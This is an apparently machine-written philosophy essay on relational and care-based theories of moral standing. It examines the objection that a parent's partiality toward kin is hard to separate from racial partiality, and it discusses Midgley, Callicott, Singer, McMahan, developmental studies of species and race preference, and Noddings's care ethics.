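# Relational and care-based approaches to moral standing, and the problem of arbitrary partiality

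## Moral standing, partiality and the charge of arbitrariness

Relational approaches to moral standing hold that a being's standing, or part of what others owe it, depends on relations such as a shared life, care given and received, an encounter, or common membership of a community. They compete with the more familiar view that a being counts because of its own characteristics, such as the ability to suffer or reason. Some relational views come from care ethics, a family of moral theories that start from caring relationships and dependence instead of general principles. Others come from Mary Midgley's writing on humans and animals, from the philosophers of technology Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, and from writers who give weight to shared humanity.

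All of these views face the same difficulty. Most people think that a parent may favour her own child, and most people now think it wrong to favour one's own race. Yet both preferences are based on a tie. Anyone who gives moral weight to ties therefore has to explain why parenthood has that weight and shared race does not.

### Standing and special duties

A being has moral standing, or moral status (the two terms are interchangeable here), if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an animal, which has standing if there is at least some reason to avoid its suffering for its own sake, regardless of the consequences for others. A fingernail has no standing, and nobody needs a reason to cut it off and throw it away. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they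 produce, understand standing as a claim to have one's interests counted in that total. Most other philosophers understand it as reasons to act for the being's sake, which can prevail even when another act would produce a better overall result.

Some philosophers allow that moral standing comes in degrees, of which full moral status is the highest. If a being has full moral status, it is wrong in nearly all circumstances to kill or experiment on it, even to save several others like it. Some philosophers also think there are strong reasons to aid such a being and to treat it fairly. Most people ascribe full moral status to human adults and infants, including those with severe cognitive impairments, and deny it to most animals. Philosophers have found it very hard to justify this combination of views.

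A being's moral standing consists of impartial reasons, which hold for every moral agent regardless of their connection to that being. According to the encyclopedia, they would hold even for an intelligent Martian. An agent-relative reason holds for a particular agent because of that agent's own position or ties. A parent has at least two reasons not to kill her child. One comes from the child's standing, and the Martian has it too. The other comes from parenthood, a special relationship that creates duties people do not have to everyone. It may well be worse to kill one's own child than a stranger's, but the two children have the same standing, so the strength of a duty to a being is a poor guide to that being's standing.

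Jeff McMahan uses this distinction to argue against relational accounts of standing. If a human infant's protection came from its tie to other humans, a Martian would lack that reason to spare the infant, but standing is supposed to bind the Martian too. He holds that relations give particular agents extra reasons, but that standing must come from a being's intrinsic properties, those it has independently of its relations. Delon (2015), in *Against Moral Intrinsicalism*, replies that McMahan and his allies assume this restriction without arguing for it.

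### The properties approach and the comparison with racism

McMahan's position is a version of the properties approach, the view that a being has standing because it has some property. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, who reject it, set it out as a three-step inference:

1. Having property P is enough to give a being moral status S.
2. A particular entity, E, has P.
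3. Therefore E has S.

Peter Singer, a utilitarian, bases moral standing on sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Tom Regan, who defended animal rights, based it on being "the subject of a life", roughly a being with experiences and a welfare of its own. Animals meet both criteria, so they have standing on either account. But accounts of this form can use other properties, as the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) stresses. If standing depended on the capacity for speech or for religious belief, most or all animals would lack it.

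Because the inference is this flexible, a racist could substitute "white skin" for P, so a properties theorist also needs an account of which properties are relevant. The philosopher Oscar Horta argues that deciding who counts means deciding whom to consider when an act may harm or benefit someone. Sentience is what makes a being open to harm and benefit, so he concludes that sentience is the relevant property. If he is right, skin colour is irrelevant, because it has no bearing on whether something can go badly for a being. A racist who accepts sentience or reason as the criterion but denies that people of other races have it is wrong about the facts. Properties theorists can therefore account for the standing of once-excluded groups, such as foreigners, racial minorities and women, with little trouble. They have more difficulty with infants, people with severe cognitive impairments, and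 animals.

Singer's best-known argument compares speciesism to racism. Speciesism means giving a being's interests more or less weight because of its species. Richard Ryder coined the word in 1970, and it names a kind of discrimination, as "racism" and "sexism" do. Singer begins from the principle of equal consideration of interests, which holds that the same amount of suffering counts the same, whoever undergoes it. Someone who discounts a person's pain because of that person's race violates this principle, and so does someone who discounts a pig's pain because the pig is not human. Both judge how much the pain matters by the sufferer's group instead of by the sufferer's interest in avoiding it.

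A defender of human priority may answer that intelligence, not species, justifies the priority, and that species merely correlates with intelligence. The usual rejoinder is the argument from species overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002, revised September 2026) uses the example of a severely disabled human being who is no more intelligent than an average pig. People who eat pigs but would be horrified to see this human killed for food cannot be basing the distinction on intelligence.

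Horta applies the same argument to relations. People do not have relations of sympathy with every human being, and an orphaned baby may have nobody at all, so a criterion based on such relations does not match the species boundary. It excludes some humans and, one could add, includes many dogs.

Singer's comparison is an objection only to the appeal to species as such. He does not claim that a pig's life and a person's life have equal weight, since self-conscious beings have interests that merely conscious ones lack. The label "speciesism" also does not settle a dispute with someone who thinks that fellow humans have a special claim. Horta includes "unjustified" in his definition, so a critic has to show that the relational justification fails before the word applies. T. M. Scanlon, for example, denies that it is prejudice to give weight to a being's human birth.

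*Facing Animals* (Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, 2014) makes its own complaint about exclusion, arguing that assumptions common to Singer and Regan tend to marginalise others despite both men's intentions. People have indeed used consciousness and rationality to rank others and to license their abuse. But in such cases people abused the criterion by lying about who met it. The charge against relational views is more serious, because it is that their criterion shuts people out even when an honest person applies it correctly.

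### Partiality and three rescues

Partiality is giving some individuals' interests more weight because of one's connection with them. According to Bernard Gert's definition of impartiality, an agent is impartial in a certain respect, with regard to a certain group, if and only if what the agent does in that respect is not influenced by which members of the group benefit or suffer. A person is therefore impartial only in particular respects and toward particular groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. She can be impartial among her children in the care she gives them, and impartial among the candidates, while preferring her own children to everyone else's.

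Three cases will serve to compare the theories. In each, a rescuer can save only one of two who are in equal danger.

- **(a) The kin case:** the rescuer's own child, or a child who is a stranger.
- **(b) The race case:** a stranger of the rescuer's own race, or a stranger of another race.
- **(c) The species case:** a human being, or a dog.

Most people would save their own child and would think worse of a parent who tossed a coin. Richard Arneson reports that most people think morality requires partiality towards those near and dear, but he finds it much less clear whether the requirement extends to clan members, neighbours or fellow nationals. In the race case, most people today would say that race gives the rescuer no reason to be partial. In the species case, most would save the human, but they would disagree about why.

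William Godwin rejected the usual view that we may favor our kin. In 1793 he imagined a fire from which a rescuer can save either Archbishop Fénelon, whose writings had benefited thousands, or a chambermaid who is the rescuer's wife or mother. He chose the archbishop, asking what "magic" there is "in the pronoun 'my'" to overturn the verdict of justice. He later made some room for natural affection, but on his early view neither kinship nor race is a reason for preference, so the race case is easy. Few philosophers have been willing to accept this view. The puzzle arises for everyone else, who wants to accept a parent's preference for their own child but reject a racist's preference for their own race.

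The distinction between impartial and agent-relative reasons does not separate kin partiality from racial partiality. If the other child's parent arrives at the water instead, that parent has most reason to save the other child, so the reason in the kin case changes with the rescuer, as agent-relative reasons do. The reason that a racially partial rescuer claims to have changes in the same way. If a white rescuer is replaced by a Black one who is partial in the same manner, the preference switches to the other stranger. Some racists make the stronger claim that one race has higher standing and that every rescuer ought to prefer it, but a racist who claims only a reason to look after his own race uses the same form of reason as the parent.

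The species case is less clear-cut, because the rescuer who saves the human might have any of three reasons: the human may have higher standing, the human may have more to lose by dying, or the rescuer may owe something to a fellow human that he does not owe to a dog. Singer and McMahan both accept that ordinary adults have more to lose than most animals, though on quite different grounds. Only the third reason is relational. In McMahan's example of a Martian rescuer, the Martian should save the human for either of the first two reasons, but the third does not apply to him.

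### Kin and race on Sidgwick's list

People have not always seen partiality towards kin and partiality towards one's own race as different in kind. In *Methods of Ethics*, his main work, the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick listed those to whom, by general agreement, a person owes special kindness. He began with parents, spouse and children, followed by other relatives to a lesser degree, then benefactors and friends, then neighbours and fellow-countrymen. He added "and perhaps we may say to those of our own race", whom he put before people he described as black or yellow. The passage ends with the general formula that we owe kindness to human beings "in proportion to their affinity to ourselves", which puts family and race on the same scale, with race further out.

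Singer's *Outsiders*, an essay on obligations across borders, quotes this passage accurately. In it, Sidgwick was reporting what he took educated people to believe, and he went straight on to say that opinion about such claims differs greatly between ages and countries. He noted that hospitality had once created stringent duties but by his time created hardly any. He sorted the special duties under four heads: ties one does not choose (such as kindred and usually citizenship), ties one does choose (such as friendship), gratitude, and pity. Race was not among his examples. None of this shows that he disapproved of racial preference, and Bart Schultz (2007), who has written at length on Sidgwick, holds that both Sidgwick and John Stuart Mill count as racist on some plausible understandings of the word. The list is good evidence that a careful observer could set kin and race side by side, with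 only a "perhaps" between them.

Singer points out that racial preference once seemed obvious to people, much as family preference still does, but the strength of that feeling did not justify it. He concludes that strength of feeling cannot by itself justify preference for compatriots or children either. He also compares Sidgwick's list with a modern one from Alasdair MacIntyre, who names family, city, guild, clan, tribe and nation, but not race, among the ties from which a person inherits obligations. Singer suspects that MacIntyre could not have included race without conceding that inherited loyalties need criticism from outside. This is a guess about MacIntyre's motives, but the omission does need a reason, and a list of inherited roles does not provide one. Singer still accepts a good deal of family partiality, provided it can be justified from an impartial point of view.

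### The arbitrariness objection

The arbitrariness objection is the charge that relational views cannot explain why favouring kin is legitimate and favouring one's race is not. In premises it runs as follows:

1. Closeness between an agent and another being, such as felt attachment or common membership, is enough by itself to justify favouring that being.
2. People can feel close in this way to members of their own race, and many have.
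3. What is enough to justify favour in one case is enough in every other case where it is present.
4. So closeness justifies a rescuer in favouring a stranger of his own race over a stranger of another race (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. A rescuer is not justified in doing that.
6. So closeness is not enough by itself to justify favour, even between parent and child (from 4 and 5, which leave premise 1 false).

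If the argument is sound, the parent's partiality may still be justified, but the justification must include something besides closeness. A relational theorist can accept the argument and look for the missing element, or dispute premise 2 on the ground that racial feeling is not the right sort of closeness. Thomas Hurka, for example, tries to find the difference by contrasting family and racial partiality.

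The objection takes two forms, depending on what "favouring" covers. Sidgwick raised both when he asked to whom people owe benevolence and how much they owe. The first form concerns who counts at all. If standing comes from a relation, then people outside the relation have none, and others cannot wrong them. Two of the other passages that Singer collects illustrate this. In *Huckleberry Finn*, Aunt Sally asks whether a steamboat explosion hurt anyone, hears that it killed a Black man, and is relieved that no one was hurt. Heinrich Himmler declared that if ten thousand Russian women collapsed from exhaustion while digging a tank ditch, this interested him only insofar as it affected the ditch. In the second form, everyone has standing but some count more than others. Horta describes donors who send money to both Europe and Africa but send more to Europe because they think lighter-skinned people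 are more important. These donors discriminate against the Africans even though they help them.

We can tell the two forms apart by changing the race case so that only the person of another race is in the water. A rescuer who thinks that this person counts for less will still recognise a duty to help, but one who thinks that the person does not count at all will see no duty, however easy the rescue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the name "Inclusion Problem" for the possibility that a society treats its full members with perfect impartiality but draws the boundary of membership arbitrarily and gives those outside far less. The first form threatens accounts on which relations create standing. The second applies more widely, to everyone who allows partiality, including a properties theorist who grants both strangers equal standing and thinks that parents have special duties.

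Several critics have made parts of this argument against relational accounts of standing. Lori Gruen, whom Delon quotes, warns that people have long excluded out-groups by appealing to relational properties such as social convention and prejudice. Vincent Müller, Kęstutis Mosakas and Anna Puzio object that Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's approach lets standing vary with social context, which invites relativism. According to the encyclopedia's entry on impartiality, a person can hold that friendship grounds obligations and deny that a common ethnic group does, but then has to say which relationships ground obligations.

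Delon replies to Gruen that relations are not all irrelevant just because some are, and he supports this with a point about consistency. Philosophers commonly hold that moral properties supervene on non-moral ones, which means that two beings cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. Suppose R is the only relation that matters morally. If two beings share all their non-relational properties but differ morally, they must differ in R. This is consistent, so the demand in premise 3 to treat like cases alike does not rule out relational reasons. But the same reasoning would work if R were "belongs to my race", just as the three-step inference would work if P were white skin, so we cannot use consistency to choose between relations.

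Relational theorists need a way to decide which relations matter morally, and this leaves them with a dilemma. If felt closeness is enough, racial favouritism is justified whenever the feeling is sincere. If some further test rules it out, that test may settle which preferences are justified, and it may not be relational. For example, a properties theorist could accept the test that a preference must not harm people who are themselves sentient, and the relation would then seem to add nothing. Henrik Skaug Sætra raises a similar objection to Coeckelbergh and Gunkel. He calls relationalism a camouflaged properties approach, because how people relate to a being depends on that being's properties. But his objection concerns what causes people to relate as they do, while the dilemma concerns what justifies their doing so, and a reply to one need not answer the other.

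In discussing whether people ought to obey custom, Sidgwick argued that one cannot rest a general obligation on one principle and fix its limits and exceptions by another. This sharpens the second half of the dilemma. If closeness grounds the duty to one's child, then closeness must also explain where such duties stop, and bringing in an impartial rule to rule out racial partiality would show that the duty had rested on something else from the start. The demand is probably too strict. A promise creates a duty because someone made it, yet the duty can lapse when keeping the promise would injure a third party, and nobody concludes from this that promises never bound people. Similarly, a tie could be a genuine source of duties within limits that come from elsewhere. A relational theorist can therefore defend extra duties to one's own child. This defense is much less help to someone who holds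 that the tie creates standing, because the limit would then have to protect a person of another race who has no tie to the rescuer and so, as yet, no standing to protect.

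## Midgley on bonds, species and race

Mary Midgley (1919–2018) was a British moral philosopher who wrote about human nature and our dealings with other animals. In *Animals and Why They Matter* (1983), she argued that philosophers who dismissed animals' claims overstated the barrier between humans and other species, while critics who condemned "speciesism" understated it. Her reply to these critics offers an answer to the arbitrariness objection. She argued that species, unlike race, is a significant grouping, so preferring one's own species differs in kind from preferring one's own race.

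### From bonds to species

Her argument has five steps:

1. Human beings are social animals, whose lives depend on bonds with particular others.
2. Emotional fellowship, not intellect, makes other creatures our fellows and entitles them to basic consideration.
3. Preference for those to whom we are close is a normal part of such a life, not a prejudice, and preference for our own species is a preference of this kind.
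4. We must know an animal's species in order to treat it properly, but we need not know a human being's race.
5. So preference for one's own species is not comparable to racism.

Midgley begins by objecting to moral philosophers who treat people as reasoners who happen to have bodies. McElwain (2016), in *The Mixed Community*, quotes her reminder that we are "not just disembodied intellects, but beings of particular kinds". She thought that feelings drive moral life, but that they go wrong when people detach them from suitable thought. If she is right, moral judgement draws partly on attachment, and philosophers cannot dismiss it as interference. Midgley (1973), in *The Concept of Beastliness*, had already described the contrary view, which she found in existentialism. On that view, people have no inborn nature, and parents who care more for their own children have simply chosen to be partial.

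The claim about fellowship comes from Midgley's 1985 essay *Persons and Non-Persons*, not from the book. The essay discusses the trial of Kenneth Le Vasseur, one of two men who released a pair of laboratory dolphins in Hawaii in 1977. He pleaded that he had acted to prevent a greater harm to "another", as the law allowed. The judge replied that "another" had to be a person, and that dolphins were property. Midgley points out that "person" has never simply meant "human being". The word comes from the Latin for an actor's mask. Romans did not apply it to slaves, and as late as 1931 a Massachusetts court held that a statute about "every person qualified to vote" did not make women eligible for juries. She suggests that people who exclude others in this way have a fixed idea of the drama around them and of who has a part in it.

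She then argues that what entitles a creature to basic consideration is "surely not intellectual capacity but emotional fellowship". In her view, a higher claim, nearer to that of human beings, depends on sensibility and on the social and emotional complexity shown in deep and lasting relationships. Apes and dolphins have these powers, whether or not anyone can teach them to talk. She is also criticizing the social contract tradition here. According to *Animal Passions*, a review of the 1983 book in Philosophy Now, she traced much of the outright dismissal of animals to theories like Thomas Hobbes's, in which obligations hold only between parties who can make an agreement.

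Midgley started from the family. She did not regard a parent's special interest in their own child as a prejudice, and she said the same of most people's readiness to rescue those close to them before strangers. She claimed that people also naturally prefer their own species, that this preference exists in every human culture, and that, unlike race prejudice, it is not a product of culture. She did not think it should always prevail. In her view, morality involves a permanent tension between special bonds and justice to outsiders, and people have to deal with it case by case.

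Midgley thought species matters to how we should treat an animal in a way that race does not matter to how we should treat a person. *Is Speciesism Like Racism?* (Woolfe, 2018) reports her view that animals vary so much that nobody can work out how to treat one without finding out its species. In her example, a zookeeper who hears that an animal is on its way cannot begin to prepare until he learns whether to expect a hippopotamus, a python or a queen bee, whereas a hotel keeper expecting a human guest does not need to ask about race. Midgley added that people who ignore species patronise animals, because they overlook what is distinctive about each kind. Lori Gruen agrees with her on this point and denies that species-based discrimination should be a synonym for bigotry.

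### The mixed community and the limits of nearness

Midgley did not conclude that humans should keep to themselves. She observed that all human communities have included animals. People could tame dogs, horses and cattle because these animals were already social, and so could form bonds with individual people, read their signals and learn whom to obey. She used the term "mixed community" for humans and animals who understand one another well enough to live together. In *‘Removing the Barriers’*, Cooper (2020) retells her example of an elephant driver who treats the idea that his elephant is angry as mere speculation, and who will soon be out of a job or dead. Even cruelty depends on this understanding, since someone in a bad temper gets little satisfaction from hitting something that cannot feel, such as a cushion.

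Midgley compared the species barrier to a tall wire fence that stops an adult in formal dress but is full of holes near the ground, where children and young animals run through. Durham University's *As mass extinctions loom these philosophers could help us rediscover our place* reports her claim that children have to be taught that they have moral obligations only to humans. This is in some tension with the idea that people naturally prefer their own species, but both can be true if the natural preference is a matter of degree. A small child might care most about people and still regard the family dog as someone who counts. Adults would then be teaching children to exclude animals, while the priority of humans would develop without teaching. Psychologists have since tested a similar claim about child development.

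Midgley also limited what closeness can justify. She called nearness "perfectly real and important" in human psychology and concluded that it matters in morality too, but not as the only or supreme factor. She warned that an exaggerated principle of nearness can become a form of egoism. She proposed something like a map of overlapping claims, rather than concentric circles in which the inner circle's claims always come first. For example, a stranger's drowning child has a stronger claim on a parent than her own child's wish to be home in time for tea. Mackintosh shares this view in *Mary Midgley, Persons and The Moral Community*, and adds that models with circles encourage a division into "us" and "them" and that no algorithm can decide conflicts between claims.

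The limits help against the more extreme kinds of racial exclusion. If distant claims can outweigh near ones, nobody may let a person of another race drown in order to do a small favour for someone of their own. Midgley also denied that compassion is in limited supply. She thought it grows with use. If so, people can care about their own group without caring less about outsiders.

The race case is harder for Midgley. Suppose that a white rescuer can save only one of two strangers, whose needs are equally urgent, and sincerely feels nearer to the one who is white. More compassion would not enable him to save both. If nearness matters in morality *because* it is a real factor in our psychology, his feeling seems to give him at least a small reason to save the white stranger, and a small reason is decisive when everything else is equal. To deny that he has even this reason, Midgley has to rely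 on her claim that race, unlike species, is not a significant grouping.

### Callicott's version

In a 1988 essay, the American environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott used Midgley's idea of the mixed community to try to reconcile animal liberation with environmental ethics. He had argued in 1980 that the two were incompatible, because the animal liberation movement defends individual animals, while environmental ethics, as he understood it, values individuals for their part in a larger whole. His model was Aldo Leopold's land ethic, which judges an act by whether it helps to keep the biotic community, meaning all living things together, intact, stable and beautiful. In the 1988 essay he proposed that domestic animals belong to the mixed community and should have whatever rights go with membership, while wild animals belong to the biotic community, and what people owe them follows from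 an ecological description of nature.

McElwain objects that Midgley's idea does not allow such a neat division. Feral cats, pigeons and squirrels live among people without being pets or livestock, and the same kind of animal can be a companion in one place and a pest in another. Midgley distinguished social claims, which sentient beings have on us, from ecological claims on behalf of forests, species and the biosphere, but she let the two overlap. Even our duties to swarms of small or distant animals can include a response to their consciousness. She also gave neither the individual nor the whole priority over the other. To reconcile the two causes, she relied on the practical points that animals and plants need each other and that the great majority of animals still live in the wild.

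The dispute bears on race because Callicott derived duties from a description of the community. He placed family members, neighbours, fellow citizens, fellow human beings, pets and other domestic animals on one spectrum of graded moral standing. If he meant this literally, a neighbour has higher standing than a foreigner, and Callicott has confused standing with special duties. His list resembles Sidgwick's but omits race, and nothing in his method explains why. An accurate description of a segregated town would mention two communities, with different duties inside each and few between them. Someone who derives duties from the facts of membership has no grounds to object to that arrangement. Midgley avoids this form of the difficulty because she never held that membership settles what is owed, but she gives up Callicott's procedure for working out what is.

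### Naturalness and its costs

Midgley did not argue that preference for one's own species is justified simply because it is natural. That reasoning would also justify jealousy and the desire for revenge, and she was not so naive about human nature. Cooper reproduces her list of human failings, which includes greed, meanness, envy and cruelty, and he interprets her as holding that our treatment of animals is wrong because it displays such vices.

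Midgley could make a better argument. A morality has to suit the creatures who are to live by it, and some preferences are so much a part of human life that people could not give them up without losing something of great value. Preference for kin is an example. A parent who would sincerely toss a coin between her own child and a stranger's could hardly have the ordinary relationship with her child, because the preference is part of that bond.

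Preference for one's own species does not obviously have the same role. A woman who gave equal weight to the pain of a dog and the pain of a human stranger could keep all her friendships and family ties. Midgley's own remarks support this, since she denied that love of animals gets in the way of love of people. The woman might still lose something, such as a sense of solidarity with human beings in general, but that is very different from attachment to a child. Bernard Williams defended such solidarity in an essay that Grau (2016) analyses in *A Sensible Speciesism?*.

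People could give up racial preference without losing any bonds. A man can love a wife and friends of his own race without any inclination to favour strangers who share it. An appeal to what people would lose therefore separates kin from race, which the appeal to naturalness could not do. But it also leaves the preference for one's species closer to racial preference than Midgley wanted. She could answer that the species preference is much harder to give up, but that difficulty does not show that the preference is valuable, and many people have found it hard to give up racial feeling.

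### Does the zookeeper's question settle who counts?

Midgley is right that telling species apart is not a prejudice, and that a zookeeper who refused to do so would harm the animals. A keeper learns from an animal's species what it needs, such as a pool for a hippopotamus, but not how much its suffering matters compared with anyone else's. Singer's principle of equal consideration already allows for different treatment, because giving equal weight to the interests of a hippopotamus and a python means housing them very differently. The zookeeper is deciding how to treat animals that already count morally. Midgley's opponents object to discounting an animal's interests, which the zookeeper has no need to do.

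The Prindle Institute's *Why Speciesism Is Not a Prejudice* distinguishes two justifications for speciesism. One uses species as evidence of something else, such as an enhanced form of sentience in human beings. The other treats species membership as important in itself. Both differ from the usual defence of racism, since the first may rest on a true or at least reasonable factual belief and the second does not rest on an empirical claim. Midgley's zookeeper example supports only the use of species as evidence, and only as evidence of needs. Steinbock reports in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* (1978) that Williams had earlier taken a similar view, holding that being human has no special moral significance in itself but reminds us of characteristics that do matter, such as the capacity to feel pain.

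The zookeeper's question also fails as a test of which preferences are legitimate, because a grouping can be significant without justifying any preference. Doctors often need to know a patient's sex and age to treat that patient properly, but nobody infers that a man has reason to pull another man out of the water before a woman. Preference can also be legitimate where the grouping tells us nothing about needs. Someone making lunch for two six-year-olds doesn't need to know which is her own, but most people think that in an emergency she may save her own child first. A test that ruled out racial preference by requiring a grouping to tell us how to treat its members would also rule out preference for kin.

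Midgley could restrict the requirement to preferences between strangers, where there is no personal bond to appeal to. She could also say that species is a more fundamental difference than sex or age, because it shapes almost everything about a creature's life, including the relationships it can have. Both replies are reasonable, but the second bases the preference on the capacity for certain relationships rather than on species, and some animals have more of that capacity than some human beings. It would then support a preference for beings with whom we can share a life, and the zookeeper's knowledge of species would be only a rough guide to which beings those are.

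### Fellowship with those outside

"Emotional fellowship" could mean an existing relationship or the ability to form one. The choice matters greatly for the person of another race who is alone in the water, who may have no such relationship but can still form one.

If a bond means an existing relationship, a stranger has no claim to basic consideration from a rescuer who feels no fellowship with them. If the ability to form relationships is enough, the stranger qualifies, since people of every race have it. Midgley's wording favours the second reading, at least for the higher claims, because she asks what "powers" justify them and answers with sensibility and social complexity, which are characteristics of the creature. Her answer excludes racism, but in the same way as the properties approach, with social and emotional capacities in place of reason.

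Cooper would reject the choice. He argues that Midgley offered no theory of what grounds moral standing, and that it is a mistake to look for one. David DeGrazia had attributed to her the view that animals' standing depends on their relationships with people, and Callicott thought that, if pressed, she would produce a theory based on feelings, like David Hume's. Cooper thinks she needs neither theory. On his reading, most people who come upon a string of ducklings just see that things matter to the ducklings, and that it matters how we treat them. A premise about sentience will not convert people who do not see this. Midgley mentions a scientist who, when asked whether sentient animals should count at all, answered "why should they?"

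This is plausible as a description of how people come to care, but it helps less when people disagree about who counts. Midgley held that equality is a tool for correcting injustice within a group whose members already count as equals, not for enlarging the group. Cooper concludes that we cannot argue people into a wider circle by pointing to a similarity they do not regard as relevant. On his account, hunter-gatherers who extend their regard for bears to wolves bring the wolves into their way of life and do not discover a new fact about them. But abolitionists did argue, with some success, from what enslaved people had in common with their masters. If relevance depended entirely on existing practice, those arguments would have been empty in any society that practised slavery.

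Cooper's own evidence makes the problem more pressing. He and Midgley point out that many early societies gave great regard to some animals, and that members of a tribe might owe duties to a bear or an eagle that they did not owe to people from another tribe. This is a good historical objection to the idea that the moral circle slowly expands from family to tribe to humanity and finally to animals. It also shows that a mixed community can include some animals while excluding people from other tribes.

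Midgley's work gives grounds for charging the slave-owner with bad faith. Cruelty and exploitation require some grasp of the victim's state of mind. *Persons and Non-Persons* notes that slaves played a large part in Roman life, and that clever slaves in Roman comedy often supply the brains that the hero lacks, though none of this gave them legal rights. A master who gives orders, expects loyalty and fears revenge treats the slave as a fellow subject, and denies that the slave is one only when the question of rights comes up. The charge therefore does not depend on a standard from outside his own practice. But it applies only to people who deal with those they exclude. Against someone who has never met the outsiders and merely leaves them to die, Midgley has to rely on the outsiders' capacities or on the vice of callousness.

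### Evidence on where the two preferences come from

In step 3 Midgley made the factual claim that people prefer their own species by nature but learn to prefer their own race. Research on the racial half of this claim began by measuring how long infants look at faces. In *Three-Month-Olds, but Not Newborns, Prefer Own-Race Faces*, Kelly, Quinn, Slater and colleagues (2005) showed white infants pairs of faces, one white and one from another ethnic group. Newborns had no preference, but three-month-olds looked longer at the white faces. Kelly and colleagues inferred that infants acquire the preference from the faces they see in their first months.

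Bar-Haim and colleagues (2006) tested that explanation in *Nature and Nurture in Own-Race Face Processing* with three groups of three-month-olds. White infants in Israel looked longer at white faces, and Black infants in Ethiopia looked longer at Black faces. Infants of Ethiopian families in Israel, who regularly saw people of both races, had no reliable preference. The comparison supports the view that exposure causes the preference, although the groups were small and the families differed in other ways too.

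Infants may look longer at a face without favouring the person. Kinzler and Spelke (2011), in *Do Infants Show Social Preferences for People Differing in Race?*, therefore tested children's choices. Ten-month-olds took toys equally from people of their own race and another, and children of two and a half gave toys equally to both. Five-year-olds, who saw the same people, said they preferred those of their own race. A social preference thus appeared some years after the difference in looking, when children have had time to learn what race means to the adults around them.

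All of this fits Midgley's view, but the same method gives a result for species that is unfavourable to it. *Is the Face-Perception System Human-Specific at Birth?* (Di Giorgio, Leo, Pascalis and colleagues, 2012) reports that newborns shown a human face beside a monkey face with closely matched visual features could tell the two apart but did not prefer the human one. In a further study a year later, three-month-olds did prefer the human face. A looking preference for human faces therefore appears at about the same age as one for faces of the infant's own race, and probably for a similar reason, since most infants see many people and no monkeys.

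In *Can Race Be Erased?*, Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides (2001) asked whether adults automatically classify one another by race. They suspected that the mind tracks alliances, and uses race only where it indicates who is on whose side. Participants saw photographs of basketball players from two rival teams, each with Black and white members, together with remarks the players had made in a quarrel. They then had to remember who had said what. Participants who confused two Black players more often than a Black player and a white one were taken to be sorting them by race. When the players wore shirts in their team's colour, participants sorted more by team and less by race, after less than four minutes of exposure. In *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014) again found that cues of alliance reduced sorting by race, but sorting by sex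 did not fall in the same way.

These experiments measured memory errors, not dislike or willingness to help. They support Midgley's view that race has no fixed place in human psychology, but also suggest that a readiness to divide people into allies and others does have one. If so, racism is a learned way of applying an old disposition. A racist could then describe his preference in Midgley's terms, as a natural concern for his own side, and a critic would have to reply that he has divided people into the wrong sides.

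The claim about species has fared worse. *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (Wilks, Caviola, Kahane and colleagues, 2021) reports two preregistered studies with a total of 622 adults and children aged five to nine. Participants chose whom to save in dilemmas where some number of humans and some number of dogs or pigs were in danger. Almost all the adults chose one human over as many as a hundred dogs or pigs. Children often chose several dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a human's. Children valued pigs less than dogs, but a majority still chose ten pigs over one human. Wilks and colleagues conclude that people probably learn from society, and late in development, to believe that humans matter far more than animals.

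Two later studies had similar results. *Children Value Animals More Than Adults Do* (Paruzel-Czachura, Maier, Warmuz and colleagues, 2024) found the same difference among 412 people in Poland. The children were six to nine years old, and the study covered chimpanzees as well as dogs, and decisions about giving a snack as well as about causing harm. *The Development of Speciesism* (McGuire, Palmer and Faber, 2023) compared 479 children, young adults and older adults. The children, aged nine to eleven, scored lower on speciesism than either adult group and were less inclined to classify farm animals as food.

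Midgley's picture of children running through the holes in the fence fits this research very well. Her claim that human priority is natural fits it less well, though the studies do not refute it entirely. A preference can be natural and appear late, as sexual attraction does, and a child of five has already absorbed many stories about lovable animals. Adults may also have learned something true in the meantime, such as how much a person loses by dying and how much others lose too. But nobody can now say that a strong preference for humans is plainly innate, in contrast to a plainly learned racial preference.

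*The Moral Standing of Animals* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2019) describes a questionnaire, developed in five studies with online samples and students, that measures how far a person gives beings different moral worth because of their species. People's scores were stable over four weeks. Those who scored higher on speciesism also tended to score higher on racism, sexism, homophobia and social dominance orientation, which is roughly the belief that some groups should rank above others. On the Uehiro Centre's blog, Caviola takes this to show that philosophers were right to compare speciesism with other prejudices.

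The correlation does not establish that much, because attitudes can go together in the same people even when only one of them is mistaken. Someone who likes hierarchies may accept a bad one and a good one for the same poor reason. A person may also agree that animals count for less because he believes they have less to lose, rather than because of their species as such. Still, the result is awkward for a defender of Midgley who thinks that concern for one's own species comes purely from fellowship. If it did, we would expect people who strongly prefer humans to be especially warm towards humans of other races, and on average they are not.

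Findings like these can correct factual premises and show how easily a preference changes. If a few minutes with coloured shirts weaken the habit of sorting people by race, a racist cannot easily claim that he cannot help it. But the origin of a preference does not decide whether it is justified. Adoptive parents have no biological tie to their child, and their attachment comes entirely from living together and giving care. Hardly anyone thinks this makes it less legitimate for them to save that child first. Infants become attached to their carers through familiarity, which is also how they come to look longer at faces of one race.

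## Care ethics and the stranger

Care ethicists think that morality begins with attachments like that of adoptive parents to their child. Nel Noddings, an American philosopher of education, gave one of the first full statements of this view in *Caring* (1984), which treats the relation between a person who cares and a person who receives care as ethically basic. She rejects principles as the main guide to conduct, partly because people who hold a principle tend to look down on those who do not share it. But if obligation comes from caring, it is not obvious what a person owes to someone she does not care about.

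### How caring creates obligation

Noddings begins with what happens in the person who cares. She calls the first element engrossment, which means attending to another person's situation until one feels it roughly as they do. The second is motivational displacement, in which the carer's energy shifts from her own projects to the other person's. Noddings gives the example of a mathematics teacher whose student hates the subject. A teacher who sets out to make him love it is projecting her own tastes onto him. An engrossed teacher asks herself how it would feel to hate mathematics and what reason such a person could find for learning it. Noddings meant receiving what the other person feels, so she avoided the word "empathy", which her dictionary defined as projecting one's personality into something. The textbook chapter *Feminist Ethics* reprints this passage.

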